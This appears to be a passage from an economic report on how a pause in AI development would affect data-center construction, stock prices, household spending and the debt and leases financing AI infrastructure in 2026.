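In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, and Brown reports that AI-related investment was one reason BEA had revised the figure up from 3.4%. Investment in computers and related equipment had grown at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Yet when BEA's first estimate came out, the economist James Hamilton described AI's net contribution as "more modest" because companies had imported so much of the equipment, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Consumer spending was also growing at 3.8%, so AI investment was far from the only thing holding the economy up. (Some of that spending came from households made richer by AI shares.)

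### What each kind of pause would do to construction

Under a training cap, existing data centers could keep running inference and companies could still build more, but laboratories would suddenly need much less computing. Serving paying customers accounted for only about 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic could use all its other machines to serve paying customers too, it could meet nearly four times as much demand without adding any.

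That might be enough for years or only for months, depending on how fast demand grew. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers run AI models, the volume of text processed grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. At that pace, demand would quadruple in about six months, and the hyperscalers would soon have a reason to build again. But customers were moving to better models during that year, and a cap would remove that source of growth. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, told NDTV that slower AI development would probably mean slower capex. A slowdown in capex seems more likely at first, because companies would hesitate to spend a trillion dollars before they knew how much demand remained.

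Data-center owners would not stop buying equipment altogether. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Replacing a sixth of that equipment each year would support some spending even if the number of data centers never grew, and newer chips could make old AI models cheaper to run. This replacement demand would help Taiwanese chipmakers more than American builders, since data-center buildings can last up to 40 years.

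In its early months, a halt to new releases would affect construction less, because the laboratories would still need data centers to train models. But as the halt continued, they would be paying for more and more capacity without being able to sell the resulting models, and they would probably order less.

A building halt as broad as the Moratorium Act would immediately hurt suppliers and construction workers. Manufacturers would lose orders for servers, transformers and cooling systems because customers would have nowhere to install them. A law that banned only new sites could do less harm. Builders put up the shell of a data center before the computers go in, so the buildings already under way would still need a good deal of equipment.

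A halt to AI services would reduce data-center construction more than a cap on training would, even if building stayed legal. Data centers would lose the AI customers whose payments justify their cost, so their owners would have no reason to build more.

### Would the workers and money go elsewhere?

The calculations so far assume that nothing replaces lost AI investment. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, disputes this assumption in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026). He objects to subtracting data-center construction from growth while holding the rest of the economy fixed, because he thinks the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

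There is good evidence that AI has been taking resources from other activities. Knightley thinks technology spending has "effectively cannibalised" other business investment, which fell year over year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment rose 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to the analyst Oliver Allen in Fortune (2026). Rainey reports that data centers squeezed out home building in the third quarter of 2026, when residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. If AI companies stopped competing for electricians, power equipment and loans, other builders could get them more cheaply.

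But investment outside AI may be weak for reasons that a pause would not fix. Bivens blames uncertainty over tariffs, deportations and the independence of the Federal Reserve, as well as a government budget that puts upward pressure on interest rates. A factory owner who has put off an expansion because of tariffs will not go ahead just because electricians are available. High mortgage rates have also held back housing, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), and Knightley adds that many people can't afford a home. The figures show AI investment rising while other investment falls, which is consistent with both explanations.

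Lower interest rates are probably the main way other spending could replace lost AI spending. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years. The Federal Reserve was trying to restrain excess demand, which a fall in AI spending would also reduce. It could then cut rates, or at least avoid raising them again, and housing would benefit most. It would have much less room to help if a pause began when the economy was weak and rates were already low. Even in late 2026 it might have hesitated to cut rates, because inflation had reached 3.8% in October and the fighting with Iran had pushed up energy prices.

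Imports also make the adjustment smaller than it looks. In the $100 example, only $40 paid for American production, so only $40 of labor and equipment needs new work. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn argues that the end of the boom could even be "close to a wash" for GDP if a dollar of lost investment and a dollar of lost imports have knock-on effects of similar size, leaving aside the damage from falling share prices. That would be nearly true in a quarter like the last one of 2025, when imports offset about four-fifths of AI investment, but too optimistic for the first quarter of 2026, when they offset less than two-fifths.

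How quickly the remaining $40 can be put to another use depends on what it pays for. An electrician can wire an apartment building instead of a data center, but only once a developer has the land, permits and financing to build it, and it may be in another state. Data centers and power generation were the only kinds of construction in which spending was growing when Knightley wrote, so few other builders would have been ready to hire thousands of people at once. Lower interest rates usually take many months to lead to new houses. Companies can quickly redirect money they have not yet spent, but not what they have already put into a specialized building.

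Yglesias is therefore more likely to be right about the third year of a pause than about its first six months. If capital spending declined gradually under a training cap, workers could finish one job and look for another, but a sudden building halt would put them out of work before interest rates could fall or other builders could start new projects. A government could reduce the damage by allowing companies to finish sites already under construction, though the extra computing capacity would weaken the limit on AI.

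## Stock prices, household wealth and what a pause would cost investors

Shareholders would lose money as soon as investors expected a pause. The market value at stake is far larger than the AI laboratories' revenue or the hyperscalers' budgets. Companies in the S&P 500 gained nearly $33 trillion in market value between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026, according to NDTV, and most of that went to companies whose future depends on AI.

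### How much of the market depends on AI

The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so the largest companies move the index most. By June 2026, the ten largest AI, cloud and chip companies made up about 38% of the index, according to fund data in Free Systems. If those ten lost half their value and no other share price changed, the index would fall about 19%.

AI's share of recent gains is higher still. The index rose 93% between the release of ChatGPT and September 2026, and 20 companies, most of them part of the AI boom, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, accounted for about 16% alone. Leaving dividends aside, a saver who put $10,000 into an index fund in November 2022 would have had $19,300 by September 2026. Nearly $7,000 of the gain would have come from the 20 companies and about $2,400 from the other 480.

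Higher profits explain part of this. The yearly profits of S&P 500 companies have grown by $320 billion since the end of 2022, and 19 companies tied to the boom account for more than half of that growth. In September 2026, Nvidia's shares cost 16 times the profit that analysts expected over the next year, compared with an average of 33 times over the previous four years. Investors may have paid less relative to expected profit because they doubted that Nvidia's profits would last. But those profits come largely from other companies' capex, which a pause could cut. Even at 16 times expected profit, Nvidia's shares would lose half their value if that profit halved and the ratio stayed the same.

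### Who owns the shares

Shares made up nearly 40% of American households' gross wealth in 2025, compared with 15% in France, according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Banque de France note by Bigot and Espic (2026). Some American households own shares directly and others through pension funds.

Stock ownership is very uneven. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a US Federal Reserve note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), reports that high-income households hold a growing share of American wealth. The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks* points out that rich people also tend to keep more of their wealth in shares, relative to housing, than poor people do. Well-off households would therefore bear most of the dollar losses from a pause.

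Many people with modest savings would lose money too. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund has about $38,000 in the ten big AI, cloud and chip companies, usually without having picked any of them. At 30 she could wait decades for prices to recover, but at 64 she might have to sell while they are still low. A retiree with a fixed pension is safer, because the employer or state that promised it has to make up the pension fund's losses.

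### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion, more than any previous listing. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At that price, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares it may have to issue later, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 and closed at $81.91. Investors who had bought at the opening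 price three trading days earlier had lost more than a quarter of their money.

The fall is weak evidence about Anthropic itself, because technology shares were selling off more widely at the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that Facebook also fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012. But the article also quotes StoneX analyst Fiona Cincotta, who expects a slowdown in data-center construction to hold back Anthropic's development and future revenue, and therefore its valuation.

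Judging by its accounts, Anthropic might be worth $235–540 billion if it could no longer train better models. It was worth about $1.07 trillion at the closing price on November 24, so a training cap might cost its shareholders some $530–835 billion. Investors in the public offering bought only about 9% of the company, so their part of that loss would be about $45–70 billion. The rest would fall mainly on insiders and earlier investors. Insiders will be allowed to sell more of their shares in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports, so the longer a government waited, the more of the loss ordinary savers would probably bear.

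### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, built a model in May 2026 to estimate what a pause would do to share prices. He was worried about his own investments and also wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. The model works as follows:

1. In late 2027, governments decide to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026.
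2. AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their unregulated pace, and spending on training falls by 90%. The unused computing becomes cheaper, which encourages more inference and makes up for part of the fall.
3. AI revenue slips from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, instead of rising to $1.52 trillion.
4. Training resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, and AI then improves at half the unregulated rate. Revenue reaches $26 trillion in 2040, compared with $201 trillion if there had been no pause.
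5. Investors mark shares down because they expect slower growth, although lower interest rates soften the blow. At first they overreact, partly because people who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell.

The S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once and is still 17.6% down after a year.

| Sector | Value before the pause, $ trillion | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 8 | −56.2% | −49.5% |
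| Hyperscalers, including Oracle | 22 | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | 3 | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | 4 | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | 35 | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | 72 | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The loss is $20 trillion at first and shrinks to $12.7 trillion within a year. More than half of the recovery comes from companies outside AI, whose shares return almost to their old level. The loss for frontier laboratories is within the 40–75% range inferred from Anthropic's accounts for a training cap.

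The length of the pause hardly affects how far the index falls. It drops 27.5% at once if the pause lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four. This is because most of the lost revenue comes after the pause, when AI still improves more slowly. In McCluskey's figures, AI companies earn about $1.8 trillion less during a two-year pause, but more than $540 trillion less over the whole period to 2040. If regulators later allow 75% of the unregulated pace instead of half, the index falls 24.5%, and if they allow only 30%, it falls 30.3%. Investors in the model therefore care much more about whether laboratories ever return to full speed than about how long they stop. If that is right, a government that had already imposed a short pause could extend it without doing much more damage to share prices. However, McCluskey tested nothing longer than four years, and a pause with no expected end could be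 much worse for investors.

These results all depend on the assumptions of one investor, McCluskey, who calls some of them fairly arbitrary. The most important is that, without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30% a year by 2040, when AI revenue would be six times the present GDP of the United States. He intends the 30% mainly as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028. Investors who expected that much growth would lose a great deal if a government prevented it. Investors in 2026 don't seem to expect nearly that much, since they pay only 16 times profit for Nvidia. If they are still as cautious in 2028, a pause would destroy less wealth than the model predicts.

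McCluskey varies how central AI is to the economy and how much of AI's value depends on new training runs. The index falls 18.9% if both are low and 35.9% if both are high. The dependence on training is the same unknown that made Anthropic's revenue under a cap hard to predict. McCluskey does not show how the result changes with the growth assumption alone.

The model's summary gives the AI sector's loss of market value as $839.51 trillion, which must be wrong, because the AI companies in the table are worth only $37 trillion before the pause and lose about $16 trillion. That figure is 7.5 times the model's estimate of the present value of all revenue lost through 2040. The program may have applied a price-to-sales multiple, which is meant for a single year's revenue, to thirteen years of revenue. The error does not seem to affect the S&P 500 result of $20 trillion, because the sector losses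 in the table add up to that amount.

### How much less households would spend

Bigot and Espic think the wealth effect works mainly in three ways. When share prices rise, households expect to have more money in the long run, can borrow more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies. A fall in share prices would reverse all three. Using data from 1990 to 2019, they estimated how American consumption responds to wealth, income, credit and unemployment. Their results suggest that rising wealth produced about half of the growth in consumption in 2025. Econbrowser reports that this estimate implies 2.7 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of wealth in shares.

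At that rate, the immediate loss in McCluskey's model would reduce spending by about $540 billion a year:

$20 trillion × 0.027 = $540 billion

This estimate assumes that American households own every share, but foreign investors, universities and charities own some. Each tenth of the market that such investors own lowers the estimate by $54 billion. As an illustration, if American households owned 70% of the market, including what they hold through funds and pensions, the estimate would fall to about $380 billion.

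The 2.7-cent estimate is also uncertain. *Surging equities and the trickle up economy* (2026), by the consulting firm RSM, uses a rate of 1.18 cents, drawing on work by Beach and colleagues. Bernard Yaros of Oxford Economics estimates 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010 (Fortune, 2025).

| Spending lost per dollar of share wealth | If US households own all the shares | If they own 70% |
|---|---|---|
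| 1.18 cents (RSM) | $240 billion | $170 billion |
| 2.7 cents (Econbrowser) | $540 billion | $380 billion |
| 5 cents (Fortune) | $1,000 billion | $700 billion |

The highest estimate, 5 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of share wealth, is probably too high. Fortune also reports it as a 0.05% rise in consumer spending for each 1% rise in share wealth. The two figures match only if households' shares are worth one year of their spending. The shares are almost certainly worth more, so the 0.05% figure would imply an effect smaller than 5 cents.

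The middle estimate is also open to doubt. Half of 2025's consumption growth would be about one percentage point, or 0.7 points of GDP growth, since consumption makes up nearly 70% of the American economy. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, puts the wealth effect that year at only 0.1 points.

The effect may be small because the people who own most of the shares change their spending least. RSM puts the change at 0.65 cents per dollar for the top fifth of households by income and 1.49 cents for everyone else. The Economist suggests that people may also react less to money in retirement accounts than to gains they can watch on a trading app. A drop as sharp as 28% could have a larger effect, however. Bigot and Espic warn that tighter credit and lost confidence could amplify a sharp fall in share prices.

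A loss of $380 billion would equal about 1.2% of present GDP, enough to reduce growth from roughly 2% to below 1% for a year. Foreign producers would bear part of the loss, though, because households buy imported goods. The loss would also exceed the $292 billion of American production that would disappear if the four hyperscalers stopped all capital spending. If it were that large, Furman, Krugman and Bernstein would be right that share prices are the main danger to the United States. At RSM's rate, the loss would be $170 billion, less than the loss from halting capital spending. Either loss would shrink as share prices recovered. If $12.7 trillion of the stock market losses remained after a year, the $380 billion would fall to about $240 billion.

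### Three market reactions

Investors have never had to price an enforced pause, but three events come close enough to test the claim that markets punish slowdowns.

The largest fall in AI shares followed news of faster progress. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it appeared to have trained cheaply. Nvidia's shares fell by about 16%, according to Free Systems, and Broadcom, Amazon and Microsoft fell too. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips and data centers than planned. This shows that any threat to chip spending, even a technical advance, can hurt AI shares badly. It is weak evidence of how investors would react to slower progress itself.

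The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was a real restriction, but share prices rose after it. Anthropic received the order after the stock market closed on Friday, June 12. On Monday, the S&P 500 rose 1.65%, the Nasdaq 3.07% and an index of chipmakers more than 5%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street rallies, Dow ends with record on US-Iran deal*. The deal between the United States and Iran had cut the price of oil by almost 5%, which eased fears of inflation. Chipmakers gained another 6.4% in one day later that week as the deal took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Climb as US-Iran Deal Eases Inflation Angst*. The market's response to the deal could easily have hidden a small loss from the withdrawal. The clearest negative reaction Free Systems found was a 3.7% fall in a thinly traded contract that tracked Anthropic's value before it listed.

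The third event was Dario Amodei's call on Saturday, September 12, 2026, for laboratories to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. When trading resumed on Monday, the S&P 500 fell only 0.48%. An index of chipmakers fell 5.9% and Nvidia 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). But the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by between 4% and 7.4%. Their shares had been falling because investors thought AI companies would take their business.

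Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, among the largest AI spenders, were also up that morning, though Amazon was down, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that hyperscalers could respond to slower progress by building less and collecting the returns on what they already had. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. This contradicts McCluskey's model, in which hyperscalers lose a third of their value, but Luria is thinking about cash over the next few years and McCluskey about growth through 2040. Luria's argument requires customers to keep paying for existing models, which they could do under a training cap but not under a halt to AI services.

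Investors also got other bad news that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, oil stood above $105 a barrel, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that week. These pressures probably explain part of the fall in the overall index, but not why software companies rose while chipmakers fell. Investors seem to have reacted to Amodei too, mostly by moving money from companies that sell AI equipment to companies that buy it or compete with AI.

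### Tolerance or disbelief

A market can stay calm because investors think a slowdown would do little harm or because they do not believe it will happen. The effect of such news on a share price is roughly:

change in price ≈ change in the chance of a pause × change in price if the pause happens

A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of a pause that would cut stock prices by 5% lowers them by 0.5%. A one-point rise in the chance of a pause that would cut them by half has the same effect. The same drop in the index could therefore mean that investors would tolerate a pause, or only that they doubt one will come.

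If the pause McCluskey describes would lower the S&P 500 by 27.8%, as he estimates, the index's drop on September 14 implies that investors raised the chance of that pause by less than two percentage points, even if Amodei caused the whole drop. The same calculation for chipmakers gives about ten points, and the two results cannot both be correct. Investors may have expected something much milder than an enforced pause, such as a cut in chip orders that left most other companies unharmed.

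There is good evidence of doubt about a lasting slowdown in both June and September. In mid-June, traders on Kalshi gave Fable a 58% chance of returning before July 1 and lowered the chance that a laboratory would announce human-level AI by April 2027 by only about five percentage points. In September, Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Giuseppe Sette of the investment technology firm Reflexivity did not expect a major slowdown because China was still in the race, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that investors could not be sure what Amodei's proposal would involve.

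The argument that investors would tolerate a slowdown depends mainly on the gains in software and hyperscaler shares in September. If investors had simply doubted that a slowdown would happen, those shares would not have moved, so some investors must have thought that slower AI development would help those companies. A training cap would therefore probably hurt chipmakers far more than the rest of the market, at least at first. But the gains don't show that the whole market would stay calm under a binding law, which might frighten investors much more than September's proposal, which laboratories could ignore.

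## Borrowing, leases and guarantees behind the data centers

A company that has borrowed to build a data center must make its payments on time even during a pause, while a shareholder who expects the pause to end can wait for prices to recover. This mattered less when the hyperscalers paid for most construction out of their own profits, but by 2026 they were bringing in lenders on a very large scale.

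### From company cash to outside money

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. A company with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or use its savings. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, although its revenue of $119.8 billion beat forecasts (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, 2026). Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029 (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, 2026). Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is −$163 billion, according to LaC News24 (2026).

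Most of the visible borrowing is in investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year in the United States between 2020 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). LaC News24 reports that they sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

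The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* gives a much higher figure, more than $370.7 billion by November 4, citing LSEG, a financial data company. October's sales could hardly explain a gap of over $150 billion. Brill's company figures, published at the end of November, total about $229 billion, including $71 billion in foreign currencies and nothing from Microsoft. Goldman Sachs thinks bonds are paying for roughly 35% of hyperscalers' capex, which would be about $255 billion of the $730 billion that the four largest expect to spend in 2026. The lower count therefore seems more likely, and LSEG may be including debt that the others leave out.

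The hyperscalers as a group can afford this debt. Brill calculates that their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Lenders are much more worried about Oracle. In October 2026, insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost a record $325,000 a year. According to udn (2026), Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and says it will not need outside money for growth after that.

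Companies have also sold shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, raised $86 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic's offering in November was larger. In June, Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Companies usually sell fewer bonds when interest rates rise, so lenders have less new debt to absorb. In 2026, bond sales and rates rose together. Vossos explains in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that hyperscalers accept higher rates because the possible profits from AI are so large. A pause would reduce those expected profits and make hyperscalers less willing to borrow at such rates, so new borrowing would probably fall quickly, but the existing debt would remain.

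### Debt in separate companies

Much of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts because it belongs to special-purpose vehicles, companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture and a private-credit firm (an investment fund that makes loans directly, as banks do) takes the majority. The joint venture owns the vehicle, which owns the land, building and servers.

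Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center works in a similar way. Meta owns 20% and the private-credit firm Blue Owl owns 80%, and the project borrowed through bonds that last about 24 years, according to Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*. This spares Meta most of the initial cost, but private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank construction loan.

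Chips can be financed the same way. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about another $35 billion against chips and other assets. Their lenders take more risk than those who lend against buildings, because chips lose value much faster.

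According to the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their own books in the second quarter, but more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun (Mint, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026). These sums include energy contracts, and some of the payments are many years away.

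Adding up every company's obligations can count the same money twice. If a laboratory promises $10 in rent to a data-center owner, and the owner promises $6 of that rent to a bank, their obligations total $16, but the bank's $6 comes out of the laboratory's $10.

### What Alphabet and Anthropic have promised to pay

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together they equal a little over two years of its revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Alphabet could probably use income from its advertising business to pay for computing capacity it didn't use for some time, but Anthropic has no comparable business.

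Anthropic's immediate position is much safer than the total suggests. Only $70 billion is due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing. It could make those payments for a year even if a pause badly hurt its sales. The main risk comes later, when suppliers deliver the rest of the capacity and larger payments come due.

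Published totals of Anthropic's commitments differ because analysts include different kinds. Grandhi counts nearly $266 billion of fixed or minimum payments for computing and about $321 billion of signed leases that have not yet begun, or $587 billion if the two do not overlap. That is $308 billion less than the total in Anthropic's amended prospectus. The gap may include contracts that Anthropic signed after June, the date of several of Grandhi's figures, and spending above the guaranteed minimums.

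The total can also depend heavily on how an analyst counts cancelable contracts. Inter Capital describes an agreement for Anthropic to rent computing from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. That could count as $45 billion, the most Anthropic might pay over the whole term, or as $3.75 billion, the cost of the notice period. The smaller figure is a better estimate of what Anthropic would owe if a pause made the machines useless to it.

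Other obligations appear only in documents from Anthropic's partners. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease in the filings of TeraWulf, a data-center company. It also found a reported $6.8 billion deal with the computing company CoreWeave in a press release, but not in any of CoreWeave's regulatory filings. An analyst using partners' documents could easily reach a different total from one using the prospectus.

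### Nvidia and its customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees the customers that buy its products. Nvidia is the main example. Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, told Reuters that Nvidia provides customers including OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Meta with $55 billion of equity investment and $111.3 billion of guarantees. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia, counting on these customers' orders, has agreed to buy $390 billion of memory chips.

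Two Nvidia deals seem to account for all the guarantees, since their amounts add up exactly to Lee's figure. Nvidia has promised to cover losses of up to $105 billion on a data-center project in Ohio, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. The filing withholds the tenant's name, but INDmoney identifies the project as OpenAI's. In a $6.3 billion deal in 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Both commitments are contingent, so Nvidia might never have to pay most of the money.

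The equity figure is less certain, since Tunguz puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $101 billion, nearly twice Lee's figure. He also finds that Nvidia waited an average of 60 days for payment, up from 45, which amounts to lending customers money for an extra two weeks.

Most of the money spent on Nvidia's chips must come from sources other than Nvidia's stakes in its customers, including hyperscalers' profits and outside lenders. Nvidia built up those stakes over years, whereas its revenue was $96 billion in a single quarter.

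The arrangement would concentrate losses from a pause on Nvidia. If a training cap made OpenAI order fewer chips, Nvidia would lose sales, its shares in OpenAI would fall in value, and it might have to pay on the Ohio guarantee. It would also still owe its suppliers for the memory. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) points out that a guarantee lowers the customer's borrowing cost by exposing Nvidia to losses if the customer does not repay. Lenders who accepted a lower interest rate because of the guarantee would be relying on Nvidia while its income was falling.

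### One data center in a pause

Suppose a developer builds a data center for $10 billion, spending $4 billion on the building and its power equipment and $6 billion on chips. It borrows $6 billion at 7% interest, repays $600 million a year and must repay the rest after five years. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modeled an expansion with a similar share of debt, nearly 60%, in a November 2026 working paper. An AI laboratory rents the site for $2 billion a year.

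A pause begins after two years, when the developer still owes $4.8 billion. The table shows the third year in two cases, one where the tenant keeps paying full rent and one where it negotiates the rent down by half.

| Third year, $ million | Full rent | Half rent |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs | 300 | 300 |
| Cash available for the loan | 1,700 | 700 |
| Interest and repayment due | 936 | 936 |
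| Surplus or shortfall | +764 | −236 |

The loan is safe as long as rent falls by no more than 38%. If rent falls by half, the developer must find $236 million elsewhere or default, and it may well choose to default. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* explains that many project loans are non-recourse, which generally means the lender can take the project and other agreed security but cannot pursue the owner for the rest.

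The lender's loss then depends largely on the price of used chips. If the building sells for $3 billion and the chips for $1.2 billion, a fifth of their original price, the lender loses $600 million, or an eighth of what it is owed. It recovers everything if the chips sell for $1.8 billion. A training cap could lower that price, because laboratories would have surplus machines to sell. A ban on new data centers might raise it, because customers who needed more computing would have to use existing sites.

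The developer could default even if the tenant never missed a payment. After five years the developer still owes $3 billion, which it would normally repay with a new loan. By then the chips are nearly worn out. If a lender values the building at $3 billion and will lend only 60% of that, the developer is $1.2 billion short. Lenders might offer more if they expected the next tenant to pay higher rent, but a pause would make that harder to believe.

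Some lenders are already worried about what happens when a data center's first lease ends. In April 2026, the developer QTS sold $4.6 billion of bonds at 5.7% interest for a Georgia data center leased to Microsoft. When it borrowed again about four months later, it paid 7.2%, according to Xataka's *Wall Street está haciendo con la deuda de los centros de datos*. Microsoft had not missed any rent, and ARPU attributes the increase to investors noticing that the debt would outlast the lease. The ratings agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

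### Why debt is less patient than equity

Suppose a pause delayed all of a company's profits by two years but did not reduce them. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year would value its shares about 17% lower. She would lose money, but the company would owe her nothing in the meantime. If it had a large loan due during those two years, however, it could default even though its profits would eventually have covered the debt.

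The length of a pause matters much more to borrowers than to the shareholders in McCluskey's model, where a four-year pause lowers the S&P 500 only slightly more than a one-year pause. A developer whose loan is due in three years might survive a one-year pause but fail during a four-year one. This weakens the suggestion that a government could extend a pause at little extra cost.

Lenders are better protected than shareholders because a failed company must repay them first. In the example, the building and chips lose more than half their original value, but the lender loses only an eighth of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su find that existing projects have substantial equity to absorb losses before lenders suffer. The expansion they model would make projects more dependent on debt, so a later pause might hurt lenders more.

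Defaults can also spread between projects that look unrelated. A bank may have lent to ten data centers, each owned by a different company, that all rent to the same two laboratories. If one laboratory stops paying, several loans fail together. When Van Nieuwerburgh and Su removed these payment links between important companies from a model of an AI downturn, private losses fell by about 30%. They did not estimate how likely such a downturn was.

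*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes long-term contracts as a kind of quasi-credit. A contract with a laboratory raises a data-center company's value, which lets the company borrow more to pay for more construction. If a pause made lenders doubt that laboratories would honor their contracts, data-center companies would lose value and might be unable to borrow, even while they were still receiving every payment.

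### Why a training cap might leave payments intact

Most AI data centers have long leases that put the risk of weak demand on the tenant, according to Moody's *Power without delivery*. Many of the largest sites are leased to hyperscalers, which could pay for idle data centers for a long time. With such a tenant, a training cap would not reduce the $764 million surplus in the example until the developer had to refinance.

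Smaller tenants, such as Anthropic, could cover their rent by switching machines from training to inference, as long as inference prices held up. A specialist computing company that rents most of its machines to one AI lab would be at greater risk than Microsoft, even under the same law.

Hyperscalers might become safer borrowers under a cap if they built less, as Luria suggested, but their purchase commitments limit how quickly they could cut back. Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments probably includes equipment that it would have to accept, or pay to cancel, even if it no longer needed it.

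None of this would help much if AI services were halted. A laboratory with no revenue would soon stop paying, and a data center full of AI chips would have few other lawful uses. The chips' market value could fall close to zero just as lenders tried to sell them.

### Who would lose money

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-center developers, computing-related financing vehicles and utilities. Much of that exposure is to companies that would easily survive a pause. Banks have been trying to pass on the risk. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that JPMorgan Chase and MUFG spent months trying to spread parts of a $38 billion loan package for data centers linked to Oracle. Banks are also exploring deals in which they keep a loan on their books but pay credit funds or insurers to cover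 part of any loss.

Pension funds, insurers and university endowments provide most of the money in private credit, according to Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts*. Retired teachers and people with annuities may therefore have an indirect financial stake in data centers, although their pension fund or insurer would normally absorb losses first. Commercial banks also lend to private-credit firms, so a bank could lose money on a data center that it had refused to finance directly.

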